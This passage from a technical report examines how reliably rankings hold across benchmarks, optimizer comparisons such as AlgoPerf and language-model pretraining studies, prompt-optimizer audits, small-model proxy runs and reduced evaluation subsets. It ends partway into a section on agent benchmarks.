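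Epoch AI found a similar level of agreement in its database, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. For scores that follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.54. The median Spearman correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Some of these correlations were calculated from as few as five models.

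Epoch AI's warning that results spanning many years inflate agreement also applies to these figures. Its contrasting example is Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories that covers only models released since December 2024. That period is short enough that other benchmarks might rank some of the models differently. A buyer comparing this year's leading models will probably find less agreement than the median of 0.73 suggests.

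### Do commonsense benchmarks predict commonsense tasks?

If a benchmark predicts other results only through the general factor, a buyer could replace it with almost any other test. A common-sense benchmark should help predict performance on other tasks that need common sense, beyond what the general factor already predicts. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, August 2026) tested this with 23 publicly downloadable models from six families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

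The researchers chose four well-known benchmarks. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Social IQA covers people's motives and reactions, and Physical IQA covers the use of objects. Critics had found faults in all four, so the researchers also ran a revised version of each, which either removed bad questions or rephrased the text.

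They compared the results with scores on eight other tasks that require a model to infer something the text leaves unsaid. These tasks are also tests with fixed answers, so their scores are easier to predict from a benchmark than the performance of a deployed system.

The rankings carried over poorly. Each benchmark's Spearman correlation with task accuracy, averaged over the eight tasks, was between 0.25 and 0.38. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by about six places, compared with an average of 7.7 if the 23 models were ordered at random. A benchmark's top three and a task's top three typically shared at most one model.

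Some of these correlations could still reflect general ability, so Gevers and Daelemans calculated partial correlations that controlled for a model's size, its family, and its scores on tests of grammar, science, mathematics and logic. None was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

Commonsense benchmarks may still measure something of their own. With only 23 models and so many adjustments, a partial correlation had to be about 0.5 to count as significant even before the correction. Some estimates remained large, notably the one between HellaSwag and TRIP, a task about whether a series of physical actions makes sense.

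The researchers also tested whether the benchmarks could help predict results for an unfamiliar model family. They fitted a formula to five families, used it to predict scores in the sixth, and repeated this with each family left out in turn. One version of the formula used only model size and the control tests, and others added the commonsense scores. They measured accuracy with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average score.

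| Task | What the model must judge | Approximate number of items | Predictions with commonsense scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a person wrongly believes | 192 | Useful (*R*² = 0.48 for accuracy) |
| TRIP | Whether physical actions make sense | 100 | Useful (0.45) |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | Somewhat useful (0.24) |
| TimeDial | Timing in a conversation | 60 | Useful for accuracy only |
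| Implicature | What a sentence implies | 121 | Useful only when all answer types count equally |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is a request | 64 | Useful only when all answer types count equally |
| CEI | How a speaker feels | 31 | Worse than using the average |
| SARC7 | The type of sarcasm | 100 | Worse than using the average |

Adding the commonsense scores to model size and the control tests improved *R*² by 0.77 for False Beliefs and 0.41 for TRIP. This seems to conflict with the partial correlations, but the prediction formula did not adjust for model family. Nine of the 23 models were older and had not been trained to follow instructions, so the commonsense scores may have helped by separating old families from new ones. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that these two tasks were also the most similar in form to the benchmarks.

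The small number of items makes some failures hard to interpret. CEI has 31 items, so a model that gets half of them right has a score with a standard error of about nine percentage points, and that much noise could hide a real relationship. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the Implicature results, where several correlations were significantly negative when all answer types counted equally.

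The revised benchmarks mostly kept the original rankings and predicted the tasks no better. WinoWhat, a rephrased version of WinoGrande, was the exception on ranking, and its correlation with False Beliefs was only 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. Repairing faulty questions can make a test fairer or easier to interpret, but anyone who wants better predictions still has to check the repaired version against outside results.

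A benchmark's subject was an equally poor guide to which tasks it would predict. Overall, benchmarks correlated less with tasks in the area they were meant to cover than with tasks in other areas. The support company should therefore be cautious about choosing a model by its Social IQA score just because customers are often upset.

### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the ImageNot and train-before-test papers, thinks people should value benchmarks mainly for their rankings. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Accuracy often changes even between similar datasets, but the rankings of ImageNet-era models were surprisingly stable.

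Hardt does not extend this claim to today's suites of many language tasks. Zhang and Hardt showed that combining varied tasks makes a ranking sensitive to irrelevant changes. Language models also differ in how much their training resembled the test. ImageNet's competitors all trained on the same images, but language model developers choose their own training data and often keep it secret.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this problem training on the test task. It differs from contamination because the model need not have seen any test questions. Training on similar questions is enough to raise its score. They argue that such training may explain why one family of models appears better than another.

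Train-before-test is meant to remove this advantage by giving every model the same training for each benchmark. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all 61 models separately on each of 24 benchmarks, using up to 50,000 training examples per benchmark, and then scored them on that benchmark's test questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
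| Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average tau between NQ-Open and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variation due to the general factor | 70% | 86% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The change was largest for NQ-Open, a test in which models write their own answers to factual questions. Qwen1.5-14B ranked 50th on it before training, just below a version of GPT-2 with about a fortieth as many parameters, and 14th afterwards.

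In the score formula for systems and environments, unequal practice creates an interaction between model and benchmark, and equal training shrinks it. The training might also have created some of the agreement, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether the same ranking appeared before training. They measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text, on articles and posts from 2025 that were too recent to be in any model's training data. Among models without instruction tuning, rankings by perplexity before fine-tuning agreed with benchmark rankings after it, with a tau of 0.78. Among instruction-tuned models, tau was 0.51.

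The first figure is good evidence that fine-tuning did not create the ranking. However, larger models tend to have both lower perplexity and better scores after training, and the models again ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The high agreement after training may therefore be due in large part to size, and may be weaker among models of similar size, which are often the ones buyers compare.

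The method is also hard to apply to many current systems. Some commercial suppliers don't let outsiders fine-tune their models easily, and many newer benchmarks come without training examples. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a reinforcement learning method that gives models practice without a training set. This method brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, into closer agreement and preserved the order of models on another pair whose rankings already agreed.

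### The model as the user gets it

A buyer may plan to use the model without further training. If a supplier has trained its model on thousands of customer-service conversations, the support company benefits from that training and has no reason to remove its effect from the comparison. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Hardt's co-author Guanhua Zhang (2026) recommends ordinary scores for finding the model that works best immediately, and train-before-test for finding the one that will adapt best to new data.

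Suppose model A would resolve 60% of customers' problems as supplied and 66% after fine-tuning on the company's old cases, while model B would resolve 55% as supplied and 70% after fine-tuning. A is the better choice if the company plans only to write instructions for the model, and B is better if it plans to fine-tune and can afford to. A company that didn't plan to fine-tune would choose the worse model for its use if it followed a train-before-test ranking that correctly put B first.

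Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary scores are a weak guide even for this company, because benchmarks of the same skill contradict one another and no benchmark matches its work exactly. They also point out that companies often adapt models to some degree. But their experiments compare benchmarks with each other and with perplexity, not with the performance of a deployed system. Two benchmarks can agree more closely after training without either better predicting how an untrained model will do at the help desk. Testing that would require ranking the same models by their scores before and after training, then comparing each ranking with the share of problems the models resolve.

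## Do optimizer rankings hold across workloads, tuning budgets and scales?

Research groups usually choose an optimizer based on training runs that use much less compute than the one they are planning. Optimizers are harder to compare than finished models because an optimizer's results depend on which settings researchers choose and when they decide training is complete.

### What optimizers do

At each training step, the computer runs the model on a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (a measure of the model's error). Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

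*w* ← *w* − *ηg*,

where *w* is a weight, *g* its gradient and *η* the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A batch is only a sample of the data, so the gradient is noisy. SGD with *momentum* steps along a running total of gradients, *m* ← *βm* + *g*, in which old gradients gradually fade. Directions on which successive batches agree build up, and much of the noise cancels. Nesterov momentum is a variant with a look-ahead correction.

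*Adam* keeps a running average of each weight's gradients, *m*, and another of their squares, *v*:

*w* ← *w* − *ηm* / (√*v* + *ε*).

A weight with gradients around 100 then moves by a similar amount to one with gradients around 0.01. The constant *ε* prevents division by zero. *AdamW*, the usual optimizer for language models, also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

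Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, but most weights in a neural network belong to matrices. *Shampoo* records how the gradients in a matrix's rows and columns vary together, and uses this to rescale updates to combinations of weights. *SOAP* applies Adam's rule in coordinates derived from Shampoo's records. *Muon* adjusts the momentum of a whole matrix so that all its independent directions have about equal strength.

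These matrix calculations take time. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of such methods, points out that an optimizer may need less training data than AdamW and still take longer to train, because each step is slower.

### When to stop and how much to tune

The ranking of two runs can change during training. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) compared two Adam runs on ImageNet that ended with errors of 24.0% and 24.4%. Their error curves crossed many times, so which run is faster depends on the target error.

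Comparisons can also mislead when optimizers are tuned for different goals. Dahl's team trained a network with AdamW for 233,333 steps, then again for 186,666 steps with the same settings. The median error was 22.6% in the longer runs and 22.7% in the shorter ones. The learning rate falls over the planned length of a run, so planning a shorter run brought the final improvement forward. If a researcher tunes a new optimizer for speed and compares it with an old AdamW result tuned for accuracy, the new optimizer could appear to save 20% of the steps when AdamW could have saved them as well.

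Settings such as the learning rate and weight decay are called hyperparameters, and choosing them by trial and error is called tuning. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) argues that differences in tuning are the main reason published comparisons contradict each other. The researchers reversed some published rankings by searching over more hyperparameters, including Adam's *ε*, which people often leave at its default value.

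Their argument is that some optimizers contain others as special cases. If *ε* is much larger than √*v*, Adam divides by a nearly constant number and its step is about (*η*/*ε*)*m*, which is the step SGD with momentum takes at a learning rate of *η*/*ε*. Adam should therefore never do worse than momentum, provided the search finds good enough hyperparameters.

That condition can fail when the number of trials is limited. Dahl and colleagues gave AdamW two sets of hyperparameter ranges and simulated a researcher who could run only 20 trials. The narrower ranges gave better results on all eight workloads, even though the wider ones contained every setting in them. On one ImageNet network, the median error was 23.3% with the narrow ranges and 24.3% with the wide ones. Anyone who gives a favoured optimizer well-chosen ranges and the competing one needlessly wide ranges can accidentally produce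 a gap of this size.

*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues, 2019) found that the ranking of optimizers on a single workload can change with the number of tuning trials, and proposed including tuning effort in the comparison. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) compared fifteen popular optimizers at four tuning budgets and found none that was best across tasks. Most of their tasks were small, and they chose the hyperparameter ranges themselves, so the inventors of some methods might have got better results.

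### A small change to the network

Even a minor change to a workload can reverse a ranking. Dahl and colleagues trained an image network, a Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10, choosing the best learning rate for each optimizer. They then changed the last block of the network by reducing its stride from two to one. The stride is how far the network's small filters move at each step across the image.

| Optimizer | Test error with the standard stride (%) | Test error with a stride of one (%) |
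|---|---|---|
| Nesterov momentum | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| AdamW | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Nesterov momentum with warmup | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The new stride raised the largest curvature of the loss at the start of training from 32 to 1052. Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. In a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature *h*, plain gradient descent overshoots further with every step if the learning rate is above 2/*h*. This limit is about 0.06 at a curvature of 32 and 0.002 at 1052. Nesterov momentum became unstable at the high learning rates that had worked before, while AdamW was almost unaffected.

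Warmup, which starts with a very low learning rate and raises it over the first 1,000 steps, solved the problem. With warmup, Nesterov momentum beat AdamW on both networks. The first two rows show a strong interaction between optimizer and workload, in the sense used earlier for systems and environments, and this small change to the training recipe removed it.

Other changes widened a gap between optimizers without changing their ranking. When the team moved the normalization layers in a translation model, Nesterov momentum, which already ranked last of four optimizers, lost almost three points on a standard measure of translation quality. The other three, including AdamW and Shampoo, each lost about half a point or less.

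### How AlgoPerf works

Dahl and colleagues concluded that researchers can compare only complete training procedures, including the tuning. They designed the AlgoPerf benchmark on this principle for the industry consortium MLCommons.

An entry's result on a workload is the real time it takes to reach a target error on data held back from training, so taking fewer steps helps only if the entry finishes sooner. The eight workloads include image classification, speech recognition, translation and predicting the properties of molecules. To set each target, the organizers ran 200 trials with each of four standard optimizers, repeated the best trial 20 times and took the median result. Every entry runs on the same type of machine, with eight Nvidia V100 chips.

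Entrants choose one of two tuning rules. Under *external tuning*, they supply a range for each hyperparameter, which must be the same for every workload. The organizers try several settings from these ranges and keep the fastest result. They do this five times and take the median. The original design allowed 20 settings each time, but the competition cut this to five to save computing time. Under *self-tuning*, any time the algorithm spends searching for settings counts towards its total, but the time limit is three times as long.

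The organizers also prepare altered workloads, for example with a different activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input). They wait until all entries are final before drawing which altered workloads to use. An entry that fails on an altered workload gets no credit for the original workload.

To combine the results, AlgoPerf divides an entry's time on each workload by the fastest entry's time. Call this ratio *r*. The entry's *performance profile*, *ρ*(*τ*), is the share of workloads on which *r* is at most *τ*, and its score is the average height of the profile between *τ* = 1 and *τ* = 4:

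score = (1/3) ∫<sub>1</sub><sup>4</sup> *ρ*(*τ*) d*τ*.

Each workload therefore contributes (4 − *r*)/3 points, or nothing if the entry fails or takes more than four times as long as the fastest. The score is the average over workloads. An entry with ratios of 1, 1.3 and 2.5 on three workloads and a failure on a fourth would get 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0 points, for a score of 0.6.

### Who won, and how firmly

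The first competition drew 18 entries from 10 teams. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of Shampoo won under external tuning, training about 28% faster on average than the baseline, AdamW with Nesterov momentum. Schedule-Free AdamW, which does not need a planned decline in the learning rate, won under self-tuning. It was about 8% faster than the self-tuning baseline, and no other self-tuning entry beat that baseline.

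These are some of the results under external tuning:

| Entry | Score | Rank by score | Average speed-up over the baseline (%) | Workloads that earned credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Shampoo | 0.78 | 1 | 28 | 7 of 8 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 0.71 | 2 | 27 | 6 of 8 |
| Generalized Adam | 0.64 | 3 | 11 | 6 of 8 |
| Baseline | 0.57 | 6 | 0 | 6 of 8 |
| CASPR Adaptive | 0.47 | 8 | 24 | 4 of 8 |

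Shampoo won because it was reliable, although it was the fastest entry on only two workloads and took more than twice as long as the fastest on translation. Five entries were the best on at least one workload, and none trained all eight successfully. A group with one workload could therefore do better with an entry that lost overall. CASPR Adaptive would have come third if entries had been ranked by average speed-up, because that average treats a failed run as if it had finished just after the time limit.

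Kasimbeg and colleagues tested how much the ranking depended on the choice of workloads by removing them one at a time. Shampoo stayed first except when they removed the molecule workload, which put Schedule-Free AdamW ahead. This happened partly because Schedule-Free AdamW took about five times as long as CASPR to train the altered molecule network, and therefore got no credit for that workload. Without CASPR in the competition, the published times would give Schedule-Free AdamW a score of about 0.81 and Shampoo about 0.80, which is too close to separate with rounded times. CASPR finished eighth but still affected the comparison between the top two, as lower-ranked entries can when a leaderboard uses win rates.

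The ranking also depended on the tuning rule. Schedule-Free AdamW came second with five external tuning trials, but its self-tuning version would have come eighth under the same scoring. The competition did not test whether the ranking would have held with the 20 trials originally planned.

### Speed-ups that shrink with scale

AlgoPerf had no workload for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. A bad choice of optimizer costs the most at this stage, and inventors of new optimizers often claim to train language models twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such optimizers against AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

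The researchers tuned each optimizer one hyperparameter at a time until no change helped. They found that a popular AdamW recipe set the learning rate far too low for a small model. Correcting it made AdamW up to twice as fast, so many claims of a twofold speed-up over AdamW may only reflect a badly tuned baseline. Using the same settings for every optimizer would also be unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion.

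To measure a speed-up, Wen's team estimated how AdamW's loss falls with the amount of training text *D*, using the formula

loss = *αD*<sup>−*B*</sup> + *c*,

where *α*, *B* and *c* are constants fitted separately for each model size. If Muon reaches some loss after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the formula says AdamW would need 13 billion, Muon's speed-up is 1.3.

The best speed-up fell from 1.4 for the smallest model to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, AdamW averaged 67.2% on a set of benchmarks and Muon 67.0%, so Muon's lower loss brought no visible benefit. The speed-ups are measured in tokens rather than time, and good implementations of the matrix methods take up to 10% longer per step, which could cancel most of a speed-up of 1.1.

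Wen and colleagues projected from 16 runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion parameters, nearly six times the largest size they tested. However, NVIDIA reports that the developers of two leading open models, Kimi K2 and GLM-5, which are much larger, used Muon. This suggests that Muon can work well at large scale, but it doesn't show how AdamW would have done on the same models.

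### Two benchmarks that disagree

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared 11 optimizers in the same year and recommended different ones. They trained 2,900 models, varying model size, batch size and length of training. Two of the best methods in their tests, AdEMAMix and MARS, were variants of Adam. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of past gradients, and MARS uses a correction intended to reduce noise.

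| Benchmark | Model size and batch size | Amount of training text | Best optimizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 130 to 520 million parameters, at least 400,000 tokens per batch | About 20 tokens per parameter | Muon |
| Wen and colleagues | The same | About 160 tokens per parameter | SOAP and Kron, another matrix method |
| Semenov and colleagues | 124 million parameters, 16,000 tokens per batch | 1 billion tokens | A version of Muon with more weight decay |
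| Semenov and colleagues | The same | Up to 16.8 billion tokens | AdEMAMix |
| Semenov and colleagues | 720 million parameters, 1 million tokens per batch | Up to 48 billion tokens | AdEMAMix and MARS |

In both benchmarks, Muon or a version of it led in shorter runs but lost its lead in longer ones. A group that tests optimizers on short runs could therefore pick the wrong one for a long run. Wen's team also found that loss curves can cross late in training, as the learning rate falls, so comparing optimizers partway through a long run can be just as misleading.

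The two benchmarks' results differ most clearly on MARS, which beat Muon in one and lost to it in the other. Wen and colleagues suggest that batch size explains much of the disagreement. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favour methods that average out the noise. This explanation fits AdEMAMix better than it fits MARS, because Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved with larger ones.

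Tuning may explain more of the disagreement about larger models, where both teams used large batches. Semenov's team carried over learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller models, while Wen's team searched again and settled on 0.004 to 0.008. Wen's team also tuned Muon's learning rate separately for different parts of the network. Rerunning one benchmark with the other's tuning protocol would show how much of the disagreement comes from tuning, but nobody has done this yet.

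### The best optimizer depends on batch size

In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (October 2026), Dang, Wen and Malladi tested how batch size affects optimizer rankings by training small language models on about 1.7 billion tokens with Adam, Lion, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo. They retuned every optimizer at each batch size so that a setting suited to only one batch size could not decide the result.

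SOAP had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, leading by up to 0.012. At 2 million tokens per batch, it fell to third, 0.021 behind Shampoo, which came first. A loss lower by 0.01 means that a model gives the correct next token about 1% more probability on average. Muon led Shampoo by 0.0035 at 512,000 tokens and trailed it by 0.0037 at 2 million, but these gaps are barely larger than the 0.003 that Wen's team treated as the smallest improvement worth acting on when tuning. The reversal between SOAP and Shampoo is more convincing, partly because a version of SOAP also lost its lead to Shampoo at 2 million tokens under a different method of controlling the size of the weights.

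With a fixed amount of text, a larger batch means fewer steps but less noise in each. The smallest batches in this experiment allowed about 13,000 steps and the largest about 800. Dang and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model in which the loss is a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. In a direction with curvature *h*, the gradient for a batch of size *B* is

*g* = *hw* + √(*c*/*B*) × random noise,

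where *w* is now the distance from the bottom of the bowl and *c* is the noise from a single example. SGD multiplies this gradient by the learning rate *η*. Newton's method, which is an idealized relative of the matrix optimizers, multiplies it by *η*/*h*, so it takes larger steps in shallow directions.

Suppose *h* is 0.01 in a shallow direction and *η* is 0.5. Without noise, SGD removes only 0.5% of the remaining distance per step and needs about 138 steps to halve it, while Newton's method halves it in one. But Newton's method also adds 100 times as much noise as SGD at each step. Small batches allow many steps, so SGD has time to make progress, and its lower noise can make it the better choice. With large batches, speed matters more because there are fewer steps and little noise. Dang and colleagues proved that the ranking of the two methods can reverse in this way even when each uses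 its best possible learning rate and momentum.

The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not that this is why SOAP and Shampoo changed places. An experiment on a language model gives that explanation partial support. Researchers switched copies of a small-batch Muon run to large batches, which raised the loss. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions removed between 35% and 59.5% of the increase for switches made before the last part of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the increase by at most 3%. Large batches therefore do much of their harm in a few steep directions, as the bowl model would suggest, but the experiment used only Muon and cannot explain the difference between SOAP and Shampoo.

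A group planning a large run could adjust its hyperparameters with a formula instead of retuning them. Dang and colleagues tested 216 such formulas for Muon on language models and 648 on images. The best one for language kept the learning rates fixed and raised the weight decay in proportion to batch size. The best one for images raised the learning rates with the square root of the batch size and left the weight decay unchanged. A group that uses one formula for every optimizer may rank them by how well the formula suits each one. It would be safer to retune and test each leading candidate at the planned run's batch size.

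### Optimizers for prompts

A company that buys its models has no weights to train, but it can use an optimizer to improve the prompts in its pipeline. *GEPA* has a language model read records of failed attempts and rewrite the prompts, and combines this with an evolutionary search. *MIPROv2* uses a statistical method to search for good combinations of instructions and worked examples.

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026), a November audit, compared both with a much simpler search, using six benchmarks and two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-8B. The search shows a language model a few random examples of the task, asks it for a prompt, tests the prompt on a small validation set and keeps the best one found. The table gives test scores in percent.

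| Benchmark | Simple search, GPT | GEPA, GPT | MIPROv2, GPT | Simple search, Qwen | GEPA, Qwen | MIPROv2, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 59.0 | 65.0 | 55.0 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 58.7 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 54.7 | 49.7 | 47.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 44.0 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 51.5 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 43.9 | 40.7 | 38.6 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 94.1 | 90.1 | 83.6 | 90.0 | 87.6 | 78.7 |
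| AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 48.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 59.3 | 58.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 59.5 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 70.6 | 67.5 |
| Average | 61.1 | 61.1 | 56.8 | 62.1 | 62.5 | 57.6 |

Without optimization, the averages were 50.2% for GPT and 51.1% for Qwen. The simple search improved on these by nearly as much as GEPA did. With GPT, it cost an average of $7.70 per benchmark, compared with $11.34 for GEPA.

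The order changed less between models than between tasks. With both models, the simple search beat GEPA on HoVer, IFBench and PUPA, and GEPA won on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math. Chen also tested a second version of GEPA, and including it gives 36 comparisons between pairs of methods on the six benchmarks. Changing the model kept the order the same in 26 and reversed it in 7, and the other 3 involved a tie. Someone choosing a prompt optimizer should therefore pay more attention to whether a benchmark resembles the job than to which of these two models produced the results.

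The tuning budgets were unequal, and the simple search's tie with GEPA in the GPT average depended on its budget for HoVer. On that benchmark, the simple search first had 620 trial calls and scored 45.7% with GPT, below GEPA's 49.7%. Chen judged this budget too small and instead reported a run with 7,068 calls, about as many as GEPA had. With the first result, the simple search would have averaged 59.6%, behind both versions of GEPA. On HotpotQA, six times as many calls narrowed GEPA's lead from 6 points to 1.3 with GPT but did not help with Qwen. On LiveBench-Math, more calls raised the validation score but lowered the test score, because a longer search has more chances to find a prompt that suits only the validation questions.

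Most of these results come from single runs, so gaps of a point or two may be noise. The audit is stronger evidence that a simple search can come close to elaborate methods than that any one method is best. The support company could start with the simple search for its help desk and switch to GEPA only if GEPA does better on customer messages that neither method has seen, with the same number of calls for both.

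## How far can an evaluation be shrunk before it picks the wrong winner?

Few developers can test every option at full size on every task. A group planning a large model compares its options on much smaller models, as in the optimizer experiments, and a team testing finished systems may run only part of a benchmark. Either shortcut can cut costs by half or far more, but sometimes changes which option ranks first.

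### Choosing training data with small models

Developers choosing training text for a language model can rarely afford to train a full-size model on every candidate collection. To test how well small models can guide this choice, Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They ranked the collections by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests and treated the ranking at 1 billion parameters as the one to predict.

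The ranking at 150 million parameters put about 80% of pairs in the right order. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, so about 60 were in the wrong order. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so training compute grows with the square of the model's size. A run at 150 million parameters therefore takes about 2% of the compute of a run at 1 billion, and testing all 25 collections at the smaller size takes a little over half the compute of a single large run.

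Many developers instead train models of several sizes on each collection and extrapolate. They fit one curve to the loss as computing increases, using the same kind of formula that Wen's team used for optimizers, and a second curve that converts loss into accuracy. They then compare the predicted accuracies at full size. This method could reveal that one collection is better for small models and another for large ones, which a ranking at a single size cannot show. But none of the eight versions the researchers tried led to better decisions than the single-size ranking for the same amount of computing. Errors in the fitted curves may explain this, since a two-point error in predicted accuracy can easily reverse the order of two collections that differ by one point.

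The tests also needed very different amounts of computing. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave useful rankings with 100,000 times less computing than the target runs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rankings beat chance only when they came from partly trained copies of the largest models.

### Why smooth measures help

A multiple-choice score changes only when the model's preferred answer changes. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and a wrong one 30%, and a better training dataset raises the right answer to 26%. The model still picks the wrong answer, so its accuracy stays the same, but the average probability it gives to right answers rises. A small model's accuracy can depend on luck with the few questions where a right and a wrong answer are nearly tied, while every question contributes to the average probability.

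Magnusson and colleagues used likelihood measures of this kind in small runs to predict which of each pair would be more accurate at full size. With 0.01% of the full-size computing, they were right for more than 80% of pairs on several benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming tests. On the programming tests, small models' accuracy had predicted little better than chance. As the runs approached full size, however, accuracy became the better predictor. The probability of the right answer leaves out how much probability the model gives to wrong ones, which probably matters more once a model is good enough to get many questions right.

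*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) compared losses instead of accuracies across ten sets of training data. The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated highly with those of models with 760 million, which used 175 times as much compute. On some tests this held even though the small models did no better than guessing. The correlation was weaker on two question-answering tests when the small models had 40 million parameters. Using small models to select individual training examples was harder. The selected data always beat random data, but the benefit started to shrink once the small model used only about a quarter of the large one's compute.

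### What small runs can miss

Researchers usually compare data collections by training a small model on each with the same settings. Wang, Wu and Lyu (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that the best settings depend on the data, so even a minor change to the settings can reverse which collection looks better. In practice, a group that trains a large model will tune the settings to the data it has chosen. The paper recommends lower learning rates in the small runs and reports that this made the conclusions much more reliable across 23 collections.

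The objection applies to the 80% figure too. In both small and large runs, Magnusson's team set learning rates and batch sizes by a formula based on model size, not on the data. The figure therefore measures how well small runs predict large runs that weren't tuned to their data either. Small runs could agree less often with large runs that were.

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, accept that a controlled small run can show a real effect of the data on a small model. Whether a large model would respond the same way is a question of external validity, and answering it requires training larger models. Magnusson's team did this up to 1 billion parameters, which leaves open how well the method works for a model a hundred times larger.

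Some abilities seem to appear only in models above a certain size, and König and colleagues argue that researchers cannot study such an ability with models too small to have it. This problem is common on reasoning benchmarks, and they cite *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) as an attempt to get around it. The paper proposes a likelihood-based measure called rBridge, which allowed a small model to outperform proxies 7 to 13 times its size.

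The objection is strongest when the small runs are scored by accuracy. If a model gets no credit until its whole answer is right, likelihood may show progress well before accuracy does. But on the two mathematics benchmarks that Magnusson's team tried, scoring small models by likelihood put over 80% of pairs in the right order only when the team also scored the large models by likelihood. When it scored the large models by accuracy, the small models' rankings were little better than chance. A group that wants correct answers to mathematics problems would still need bigger runs.

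### Running fewer questions

For finished systems, the simplest way to save money is to run a random sample of the questions. Suppose a benchmark has 519 questions, and on 20% of them exactly one of two systems is right. If the better system leads by *δ* on the full benchmark, its lead on *k* random questions has a standard error of about

√[(0.2 − *δ*²)/*k* × (1 − *k*/519)].

This gives the following chances that the sample puts the better system ahead.

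| Lead on the full benchmark | 100 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 69% | 79% | 97% |
| 5 points | 89% | 98% | Over 99% |

A fifth of the questions is enough to detect most clear leads, but it will often pick the wrong winner when the top candidates are close. The risk is greater with many candidates, because any of several close rivals could come out ahead by chance on the sampled questions.

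If a team has results from earlier systems, it can do better with a *stratified* subset. The team sorts the questions by how many earlier systems got them right, divides the list into equal groups and takes one question from each. The subset then cannot end up with too many easy questions by chance.

*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system together. In its simplest form, the chance that system *s* passes question *i* is

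*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ<sub>s</sub>* − *β<sub>i</sub>*)</sup>),

where *θ<sub>s</sub>* is the system's ability and *β<sub>i</sub>* the question's difficulty. Take two systems with abilities of 1 and 1.5. On a question of difficulty 1, their chances are 50% and 62%. On one of difficulty 5, they are 2% and 3%, so it would take a great many such questions to tell the systems apart. The information a question provides about ability is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), which is highest at 50%. In *adaptive testing*, a program re-estimates the system's ability after each answer and picks the most informative question next.

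### Eight agent benchmarks

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* applies this idea by keeping only the tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The ranking on the remaining tasks had an average Spearman correlation of 0.90 to 0.98 with the full ranking, while the worst random subset of the same size had a correlation of only 0.54. This filter was unsuitable for an eighth benchmark, SciCode, because only four of its 65 tasks were in the range.

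The study also tested how well subsets predict the full scores of agents whose results were not used to choose the tasks. In the table, *R*² measures how well a formula based on the subset predicted those scores. The first figure in each pair is for the selection method that worked best on each benchmark, and the second is the average over all methods.

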